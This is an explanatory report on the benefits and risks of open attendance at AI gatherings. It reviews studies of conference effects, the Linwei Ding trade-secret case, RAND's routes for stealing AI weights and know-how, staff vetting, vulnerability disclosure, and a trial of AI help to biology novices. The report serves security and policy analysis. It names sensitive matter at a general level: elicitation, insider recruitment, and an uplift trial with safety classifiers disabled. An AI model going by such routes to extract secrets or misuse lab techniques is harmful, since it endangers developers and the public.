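### Scientists cut off by the First World War

War in 1914 split most leading scientific nations into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Scientists had held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but held only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Organisers excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919 and still excluded them from about half in 1925. Albert Einstein was the only German invited to the Solvay physics conferences of 1921 and 1924, and he declined the second invitation because none of his German colleagues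 had received one.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how this affected science. They first examined 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930, comparing the share of references to recent enemy research with the share to recent research from the author's own country. They estimated that after 1914 the enemy share fell by about 22 percentage points relative to the home share, a drop equal to about 85% of the pre-war enemy share. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, was 3 points.

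Scientists were more likely to be unaware of the enemy's newer work than to know about it and refuse to cite it. An author with a grudge would presumably have stopped citing the enemy's prewar research too, but those citations did not fall in the same way.

Iaria and colleagues then asked whether losing this knowledge made scientists less productive. They followed 8,734 university scientists and compared fields that had relied on the best enemy research with fields that had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German research, and American biologists much less. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 33% relative to the biologists'. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 9% to 57%.

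The study's main weakness as evidence about meetings is that scientists lost access to journals at the same time. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. The study therefore shows that cutting researchers off from each other does great damage, but not how much of that damage came from missing conferences.

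By the early 1920s the journal's delay was down to about 100 days, but Germans were still barred from many conferences. If slow journals alone explained the fall in citations of enemy research, those citations should have started to recover. Instead, the relative fall was 25 points during the boycott, compared with 22 during the war, which might mean the closed conferences mattered. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and the citation measure reaches back five years, so it would have been slow to show a recovery.

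### The meeting that a hurricane cancelled

Hurricane Isaac came much closer to removing a meeting and nothing else. In 2012, it forced the American Political Science Association (APSA) to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice. The programme was complete, so researchers could later identify every paper scheduled for presentation. Journals, email and websites kept working.

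De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the cancellation to estimate a conference's effect on a paper. They collected 29,142 papers from the 2009 to 2012 programmes of APSA's meeting and a similar meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association, which took place as usual every year. They analysed citations for 15,144 of these papers, made up of all the APSA papers and a random fifth of the Midwest ones.

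Their main citation result can be worked through in a few steps. Four years after the planned meeting, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled conference had at least one citation. Comparing that figure with earlier APSA papers would be unfair, because a paper from 2009 had had three more years to collect citations. The Midwest papers also differed in age, but nobody cancelled their conference. The change in the Midwest figures therefore indicates how far the APSA figure would have fallen anyway, and subtracting it leaves the effect of the cancellation:

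effect = (A₂₀₁₂ − A₂₀₀₉₋₁₁) − (M₂₀₁₂ − M₂₀₀₉₋₁₁)

A is the share of APSA papers with at least one citation, and M is the same share for Midwest papers. Suppose A had fallen from 26% to 14.5% and M from 16% to 10.2%. All of these numbers except the 14.5% are invented. A would have fallen by 11.5 points and M by 5.8, so the cancellation would account for the 5.7-point difference.

The actual estimate is also 5.7 points, but it comes from a regression that further adjusts for a steady trend in APSA's results and for differences in the number of authors, their publication records and their institutions. If the meeting had gone ahead, about 20.2% of the papers would have had a citation instead of 14.5%, an increase of 39%.

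The standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95% range runs from just above zero to about 11 points. The table shows how the estimate changes with the papers and adjustments used. A negative number in the last column would mean the cancellation helped.

| Papers | Adjustment | Fall in the chance of any citation, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No author or paper details | 6.6 | 1.1 to 12.1 |
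| All | Paper details and institution | 5.7 | 0.1 to 11.2 |
| All | Paper details, same author's papers compared | 9.1 | 2.0 to 16.2 |
| Closely matched | Paper details and institution | 4.7 | −2.4 to 11.8 |
| Closely matched | Paper details, same author's papers compared | 8.8 | −2.2 to 19.9 |

All five estimates have the same sign, but both ranges for the closely matched papers include zero. Matching discards more than half the papers, so the ranges may be wider only because the sample is smaller.

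A more basic weakness is that only one meeting was cancelled. The standard errors reflect thousands of papers, but if APSA happened to accept weaker papers in 2012, the method would attribute their poor results to the hurricane. De Leon and McQuillin checked for this and found that the accepted authors' records had changed in similar ways at both meetings. The true effect could also be larger than they estimated, because participants still got some of the benefits of a conference. They had already prepared their talks, and APSA posted a printed programme to everyone.

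### Learning by speaking and learning by listening

A presented paper could gain citations because people in the audience learn about it, or because the author gets useful comments and improves it. De Leon and McQuillin call these effects "advertisement" and "maturation". The difference matters for admission because in maturation, knowledge passes from the audience to the speaker.

For less established authors, they found that the extra citations came mainly from maturation. People who had been at the conference did not account for a disproportionate share of these citations, whereas one would expect them to if the talk had simply advertised the paper. Papers from the cancelled meeting were also about 6 percentage points less likely to be on Google Scholar two years later (standard error 2.6). Some authors may have abandoned projects that they would have continued after a helpful discussion.

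The evidence that listeners learned from the talks is weaker. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, the cancellation lowered the probability of a citation from someone in the same session by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. That is large against an average of about 2%, but it could plausibly be due to chance. The effect was clearer for authors who already had a strong record.

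Some of the gain may also have come at other authors' expense. The cancellation may have slightly increased citations for authors at the top ten institutions, although nearly all of these estimates could be due to chance. If people who miss one paper cite another instead, a conference benefits its speakers more than it benefits the field.

### New collaborators

Meetings may also pass on knowledge indirectly, by introducing people who then work together. Tacit knowledge seems most likely to spread this way. According to a University of Kent summary, *Lost in the Storm*, a companion study of the same hurricane, found that a conference raises the chance of writing a paper with another participant by close to 18%. De Leon and McQuillin report the result as a 16% fall caused by the cancellation. New collaborations were also more likely to form within existing cliques after the cancellation.

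However, when the researchers adjusted for quality, they found that the participants did not go on to produce fewer papers. People who missed the meeting seem to have found other work to do, often with people they already knew.

The APSA meeting had about 3,000 presenters, whereas many AI safety workshops are more like the Gordon Research Conferences, where scientists discuss unpublished work and have free afternoons for informal conversation (Gordon Research Conferences, *About GRC*). In *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, Chai and Freeman (2019) used records of who took part in these conferences to study the effects of spending a short time in the same place.

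Records of this kind are hard to interpret because scientists choose which conferences to attend. A chemist moving into a new field may find new co-authors at its conference, but she might have found them anyway. De Leon and McQuillin described the correlation in an earlier version of the study as consistent with their own results. The study adds some support from a more relevant type of meeting, but it is weaker evidence of causation than the hurricane study.

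An experiment can avoid the problem that people choose which gatherings to attend. In *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration*, Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues (2012) brought together scientists from the hospitals and research centres of Harvard Medical School. De Leon and McQuillin summarise a later version as finding that a single 90-minute brainstorming session could substantially increase the chance that participants collaborated. The participants all worked within one institution, where it is easy to meet again, so strangers who fly home to different countries might benefit less from such a session.

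*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* examines scientists who served together on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health. It uses differences in when each scientist served to separate the effect of meeting from the effect of having similar interests. Pairs cited each other more for up to ten years after serving together. The effect grew with the number of times they had interacted, so familiarity seems to matter as well as knowing of each other's work. However, some of the extra citations could be courtesy, and serving on a grant panel involves closer joint work than attending the same lecture.

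### What firms learn at computer science conferences

Academics generally want other people to use their findings. Firms are a somewhat better stand-in for an unwelcome attendee, because they may go to a conference to pick up ideas for their own advantage. *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024) covers 4,800 firms and 6,846 computer science conferences held between 1996 and 2010. It counts a firm as having used a paper if one of the firm's patents cites it.

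For each firm, the researchers compared papers from conferences it took part in with papers from other conferences of the same year that were similar in subject and quality. Firms were more likely to cite the papers from their own conferences. This comparison alone doesn't prove that firms learned anything there, since a firm will naturally choose the conferences with the most papers it can use.

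Baruffaldi and Poege therefore used airline routes. Suppose two scientists have written equally useful papers, but only one can fly direct to the city where a firm is attending a conference. That scientist is more likely to present there, for a reason unrelated to the paper. If the firm is also more likely to cite papers whose authors had a direct flight, the encounter at the conference is probably the cause. They found such an effect, and it was larger than the one from the simple comparison.

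This method fails if direct flights affect citations in some other way. Scientists who live near a large airport might be better known, for example, or meet the firm's staff on other trips. The researchers adjusted for many differences between papers but could not rule out every such link. Patents also omit anything a firm uses but keeps secret, as a hostile attendee would.

Firms did not measurably benefit if they contributed little research and did not sponsor the conference, or if they sponsored it without presenting papers. The gains went mainly to prominent firms and came mainly from prominent scientists. Baruffaldi and Poege attribute this to reputation, arguing that researchers talk more freely to people whose work they respect and who may have something to offer in return.

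The data cover only firms that presented or sponsored, so this result might suggest, but does not establish, that a stranger who only listens learns very little. A firm whose engineer bought a ticket and listened would count as absent. If such listeners do learn a lot, the study would have underestimated the effect of attending.

### Who loses most by being excluded

These studies differ on who gains the most from contact. In political science, authors with few or no publications and those outside the top ten institutions gained the most. In computer science, firms that were already prominent did. Iaria and colleagues found that, among the scientists cut off by the First World War, the output of papers fell 5 to 15 times as much for those with above-average productivity as for the rest.

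The results may differ because the studies measured different benefits. A doctoral student can use comments on her draft even if she knows nobody in the room. Using someone else's latest discovery takes more skill, and often a contact who will explain it. If this is right, a workshop that admits only established researchers may spread new findings well among them, but it denies newcomers much of the help they would have received. That loss would matter more to organisers who want to bring people into AI safety than to those who want experts to compare results.

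### From useful knowledge to misuse

All of this evidence is about people who used knowledge openly, in papers or patents. In the marginal-risk model, it suggests that the share of new content, s, is often above zero, but it provides no information about the chance of misuse, p, or the resulting harm, H.

A hostile attendee gains in a way that matters only if some of what people share is dangerous and the attendee can apply it. The studies do not distinguish citations for a method of attacking an AI system from citations for a better way to plot a graph. An author who gains from a conference usually has a half-finished project that can use the new information, and an attacker would need something similar.

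A spy would also have to get people to talk to him. The results for firms suggest that this is harder for outsiders, but that is not very reassuring, because a spy with real publications and something to offer in return looks much like the participants who learned the most.

Average effects are also a poor guide to rare events. Even if the typical talk taught its audience nothing, a speaker could still reveal a dangerous method in one sentence, and no study of thousands of ordinary papers would detect it. A conference could also raise citations by 39% without any participant hearing anything harmful. A more direct test would compare how well attendees and equally skilled people who only read the papers can later perform a task, using a safe substitute for any harmful one.

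These studies apply more directly to the benefits of wider attendance than to its risks, because a defender who attends an AI security workshop resembles the researchers studied much more closely than an attacker does. However, a citation still doesn't show that anyone built a working defence.

### Preprints, recordings and online attendance

The advertising effect of a conference is probably smaller in AI than it was in political science in 2012. AI researchers usually post their papers online before the conference, and many organisers also post the talks, so people who miss a talk can still read the paper. Two years after the cancelled 2012 political science meeting, de Leon and McQuillin could find only 27% of its papers on Google Scholar. For many of the others, the talk may have been the only chance to hear about the work.

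The benefit of attending may not have disappeared, because researchers still have to notice a paper before they can use it. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in reaching the frontier today is identifying it among the millions of papers published each year. A personal recommendation at a conference could be more useful in a field like AI, where there are too many papers to read. The papers that firms learned from in the computer science study were also published in proceedings, so the conference gave those firms something beyond publication. But those data end in 2010, and recordings and preprints have become much more common since.

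A recording includes the talk but not the questions, comments and introductions. A student who doesn't get a place therefore loses the chance for comments on her own work, which were the main benefit for less established authors in the hurricane study. Someone who only wants to hear about a dangerous method can still watch the video.

Online attendance falls between attending in person and being shut out. EA Global's online guests reported far fewer new connections than in-person guests, but they were not randomly assigned to attend online. Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences* (2025) describes research using data from Scialog, the organisation's series of meetings for starting new collaborations. The researchers model how scientific discussions develop, and are now studying how facilitators affect who speaks and who ends up working together. If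 good facilitators can make up for some of what people lose online, organisers could offer more to researchers who can't get a visa.

Evidence on visas themselves is harder to interpret. de Leon and McQuillin cite a 2017 study by Orazbayev, which found that stricter immigration policies are associated with fewer citations between countries. Missed conferences could be part of the reason, but countries that make it hard for each other's citizens to visit may also have fewer shared projects and worse political relations. The Chinese boycott of NeurIPS would also be difficult to learn from, because it affected funding, submissions and reviewing as well as attendance.

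The NeurIPS registration lottery of 2024 could provide a better test. If the organisers kept the list of entrants, researchers could compare winners with losers and see whether the winners later cited more of the work presented there or found more new co-authors. They should group everyone by lottery result, including winners who stayed at home and losers who got in some other way, because dropping those people would again let people's choices about attending bias the comparison. Two years is long enough for some citations to appear. The losers could have read nearly all the papers online.

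## Evidence on leaks, espionage and misuse

The clearest evidence that open attendance does harm would be a case in which somebody learned something at an AI gathering and used it to hurt people. The better-documented cases are different. In some, intelligence officers arranged the meeting themselves, and in a prominent theft of AI secrets, an employee copied his company's files.

### Spies who host the meeting

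In 2022 a US court sentenced Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation had accepted an invitation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, where he met Xu, who was using a false name. Xu later asked him for technical details of the company's designs, but by then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI.

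Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service, described a similar operation in his 2024 threat assessment. A foreign intelligence team invited Australian academics and political figures to a conference abroad and paid their expenses. Many of the other guests were members of the team posing as officials. According to Burgess, one of the academics was giving the team information about Australia's defence priorities within weeks. He named neither the country nor the academic, so outsiders cannot check his account the way they can check the evidence against Xu.

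In both cases the spies controlled the guest list, so a stricter admission rule at another conference would not have stopped them. But the cases support the idea that meetings matter mainly for the contacts people make. Xu only needed the engineer to stay in touch after his talk, not to reveal anything important in it.

Security services also give academics and others general advice. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises academics on the risks of attending conferences abroad. In June 2025, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency issued a training aid on elicitation, the practice of drawing information out of people through apparently innocent conversation. This advice shows that officials take the risk seriously. It doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because an agency may sensibly warn thousands of people about something it has seen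 a few times. The agencies may also know of cases they cannot publish. But the Corson panel, which they briefed in secret in 1982, concluded that open science accounted for very little of the technology the Soviet Union acquired.

Neither Xu's case nor the Australian one involved an AI gathering. The evidence on such gatherings consists of expert opinion and cases from related settings.

### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

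Linwei Ding, a software engineer, took AI secrets from Google while working there, not by attending a conference. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he joined the company in 2019 and, starting in May 2022, spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

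Meanwhile he was pursuing business in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a young company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own firm, Zhisuan, which planned to replicate and improve on Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. They also said an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

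Reports differ on how much he took. Mint gives more than 500 files and the 2025 indictment more than 1,000, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives about 14,000 pages. Even the smallest figure is far more than anyone could remember from a talk.

The Ding case is a weaker example of espionage than it first appeared. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August a federal judge threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

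Ding's convictions for theft stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The copying had ended more than three years earlier, so checking sanctions lists at the time would not have revealed the connection.

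Most other admission checks would not have caught Ding either. He became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, so the deemed-export rule did not cover him when he started copying, and he would have been eligible to attend under MIT Lincoln Laboratory's rule for its unclassified sessions. He also had a real job at Google, and few applicants to an AI workshop could offer a better reference.

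According to Infobae, the defence argued at trial that a large number of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury did not accept this as a defence, but if it was true, more people inside the company may have had access to the secrets than attend most AI safety workshops.

Copying files leaves records on a company's computers that investigators can show to a jury, but a conversation over dinner usually leaves no record. The known cases would therefore consist mostly of copied files even if just as much leaked through conversation, so Ding's case doesn't show that employees who copy files do more damage than people who talk too much.

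### The routes on RAND's list

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 distinct routes attackers might use to steal an advanced AI model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, and listed 44 routes in nine categories.

Many of the attack routes are familiar from ordinary computer security. Attackers may exploit unpatched software, steal passwords, find a badly configured database, or tamper with a product the company gets from a supplier. They may also break into a building, listen in on meetings, or bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee. A patient intelligence service could train a promising candidate to get a job at the company.

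The six routes new to the 2026 list include elicitation, surveillance from outside or inside a building, reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, and former employees. These routes matter more for know-how than for weights, because a model's weights are too large to convey in conversation, while a researcher may be able to explain a useful training technique in a few sentences.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, given enough computing power. Someone who learns a technique needs data, computing power and skilled engineers to apply it, but can then use it in successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had learned the method before its publication could have made every later language model much more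 usable. An attendee who lacks the resources to apply a technique could still sell what they heard to someone better equipped.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat conferences as a serious risk. They warn that employees may give away sensitive information in presentations, in casual conversation and at social events, and that AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Drafts of talks are also extra copies of sensitive material, and laptops used at a conference venue have less physical protection than in the office.

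This assessment rests largely on the judgement of 20 experts, who took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 or contributed separately. They rated how feasible each route was for attackers of different abilities, and consistently put human intelligence at the top of their concerns. Some routes have been used in real cases. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which went undiscovered until 1952. For elicitation, the researchers cite the US training aid but no actual case, at an AI conference or anywhere else. The experts may well be right, but feasibility ratings don't show how often attackers use a route.

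The table compares some of these routes by how much a meeting would help the attacker. The last two columns are inferences from how each route works.

| Route | What it can yield | Part a meeting could play | Who can best reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies files | Documents, code or weights | None needed | The employer, by monitoring access |
| Someone draws out information in conversation | Short technical ideas | Direct | The employer, by telling staff what to keep to themselves |
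| Someone reads a screen | Fragments of code or a diagram | Direct | The attendee, by not working in public |
| An intelligence service recruits an employee | Whatever that employee can reach | The introduction | The employer, by vetting and monitoring |
| Hackers break in remotely | Code or weights | Little | The employer's security team |

In every row, the employer or the attendee can do more than the organiser. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list similar protections, starting with security training and sharing information only with teams that need it. Against leading intelligence services, they add strict policies on foreign travel and a review of what staff publish. An organiser's guest list may help a little, but a company depends on it less if it has told its employees which subjects to avoid.

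### Vetting laboratory staff

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, proposes a way for AI companies to keep employing foreign researchers without giving everyone the same access. It followed an export order that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models. The proposal adapts technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip companies already use to specify who may see controlled technology and under what conditions.

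Vetting would depend on how much harm an employee could do with their access. For most staff, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. It would also review the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire on matters such as foreign influence and money troubles, and the company would keep vetting them for as long as they had that access.

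The contacts review is meant to replace a judgement based on nationality. It borrows from US arms-export rules, which in some circumstances call for checks on regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Such a review would cover Ding's relevant ties, which were to two companies and which he kept secret. But a check when he joined Google in 2019 would have missed his talks with Rongshu, which came about three years later. Repeated vetting might have found them if he had answered truthfully.

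The proposal's grading is its most useful part for events, and it would suit a conference with open talks and a small screened session. An organiser could check names against a sanctions list for the talks and vet people thoroughly only for the session.

The review of contacts would be much harder to copy. According to a count cited by Just Security, 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their undergraduate degree in China. Many of them presumably still have friends, relatives and co-authors there. A company can interview an employee and decide whether a contact matters, but a volunteer reading 400 applications will probably turn down anyone whose contacts look complicated. The rule could therefore lead to judging people by nationality, which it was meant to avoid.

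Such judgements can go badly wrong. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that, under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. Some academics fear that AI vetting of Pentagon-funded professors will repeat the mistake, because AI tools can confuse the timing and nature of research partnerships. Prosecutors had far more information about those scientists than a conference organiser has about an applicant.

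Other parts of the proposal do not apply to gatherings. It recommends logging employees' exchanges with internal models, but nobody can log the conversations at a reception. Continuous vetting, which makes sense for someone who will have access for years, does not make sense for someone who attends for two days.

Employment law also complicates vetting. In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. One witness told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. These rules concern employment, so they may not apply to an event, but privacy laws could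 still limit what an organiser may collect.

An organiser could instead rely on someone else's vetting. MIT Lincoln Laboratory does this by asking an employer's security officer to certify an attendee's clearance. If AI companies adopted graded vetting, they could similarly confirm which staff they trust with a given kind of material. This would take the organiser little work, but it would exclude independent researchers and most academics, who have no company to vouch for them. It also would not have screened out Ding, because Google trusted him.

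### What happened after people disclosed software flaws

Computer security researchers have measured what happens after dangerous information becomes public. They can do this because attackers try to exploit software flaws thousands of times, and internet sensors record the attempts.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used data from 14 honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so nearly all the traffic it receives is suspicious. The data covered nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003, totalling 58 days. The researchers counted attempts to exploit each of 328 software flaws picked at random from a public database. They then compared the counts for flaws that were still secret, flaws that were public but had no patch, and flaws that had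 a patch.

Their model of attacks starts from a simple product:

expected successful attacks = k × n × (1 − θ)

Here k is the number of attacks launched, n is the share of computers with the flaw, and θ is the share of users who have correctly patched it. To take invented figures, suppose attackers launch 1,000 attacks, 20% of computers have the flaw and 10% of users have patched, so about 180 attacks succeed. If publication doubles the number of attacks but raises the share of users who have patched to 60%, 160 succeed and the public is slightly better off. If publication doubles the attacks and nobody else patches, 360 succeed. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on how much it increases attacks and patching, which theory alone can't settle.

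In the data, attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until publication and then fell rapidly. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, although they gradually rose again. Releasing a patch for a flaw that had been secret caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. A likely reason for the spike is that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

The study used honeypots, which don't record attacks aimed at a particular organisation or carried out by its own employees. An AI company might worry most about those kinds of attack. The flaws also came from a public database, so every "secret" flaw in the sample was later disclosed. The results might differ for flaws that were never disclosed.

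Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, studied a question closer to the choice between an open and a closed meeting. They compared attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws under limited disclosure, in which the finder typically tells the software's maker or a trusted intermediary first. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and increased the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. A 2015 journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, makes the same comparison and also finds that full disclosure accelerates attacks.

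The two sets of results are compatible, because attacks can start sooner after full disclosure and still fall later as users protect themselves. Together, the results favour telling defenders first and everyone else once a fix is ready, while expecting some attacks when the patch comes out. This supports closed sessions for people who can fix a problem, but not permanent secrecy.

The harm from disclosure is also very uneven. Allodi, in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation?*, analysed 75.7 million attacks on 374 software flaws between 2009 and 2012, and found that in general less than 10% of the flaws accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. Attackers had used all 374, so the share of all known flaws that accounts for most attacks must be smaller still. If dangerous content at AI meetings is similarly concentrated, screening every attendee is wasteful, and organisers would do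 better to identify the few risky talks, provided they can recognise them in advance.

Studies of disclosure are only a rough guide to the harm from letting someone attend a talk, and could overstate or understate it. A public notice can reach anyone in the world and may include working code that an attacker can run. A talk reaches the people in the room and whoever they tell, and a listener may leave with only half of the idea. However, attendees can also ask questions and make useful contacts.

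Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse is harder to fix than a software flaw. Developers cannot update copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so telling them about a problem before publishing it may achieve much less than it would for a software flaw.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A person who gets dangerous information may still be unable to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

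The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone with objectives but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

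Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. With so few successes, the 95% range for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to raising it more than two and a half times. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

Both groups in the trial could search the web, so it tested what AI adds to the internet, not the effect of having information at all. In the internet group, about 93% failed to complete the core sequence despite having access to search engines, databases, textbooks and videos for eight weeks. If the same is true of other difficult laboratory work, admitting a complete novice to a biology talk adds very little risk, however much they learn from it.

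AI may still have helped. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

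The results on tacit knowledge are mixed. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so watching the work on video may replace some of the contact that Collins's laser builders needed. If so, posting a recorded demonstration could teach a stranger more skill than letting them attend a lecture.

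Assembling the DNA was much harder, and it took more than manual skill. People also had to choose the correct fragments and reagents, and the AI models often gave them the wrong ones. An experienced biologist might have corrected such a mistake in a few minutes.

The trial could not test this because its rules prohibited human help. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. The trial therefore did not measure what a novice would gain from a workshop, a friendly expert or a week in someone else's laboratory. Its results also don't apply to trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer and know what to ask next. Trained biologists are closer than the trial's undergraduates to the capable attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

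The results also don't show what people could do with the AI models of late 2026, because the participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, in which the attacker would have to find a laboratory, buy the materials and link the separate tasks together. Repeating the trial with current models, and adding a third group that could spend a day with an expert, would show how much of the remaining difficulty a conversation can remove.
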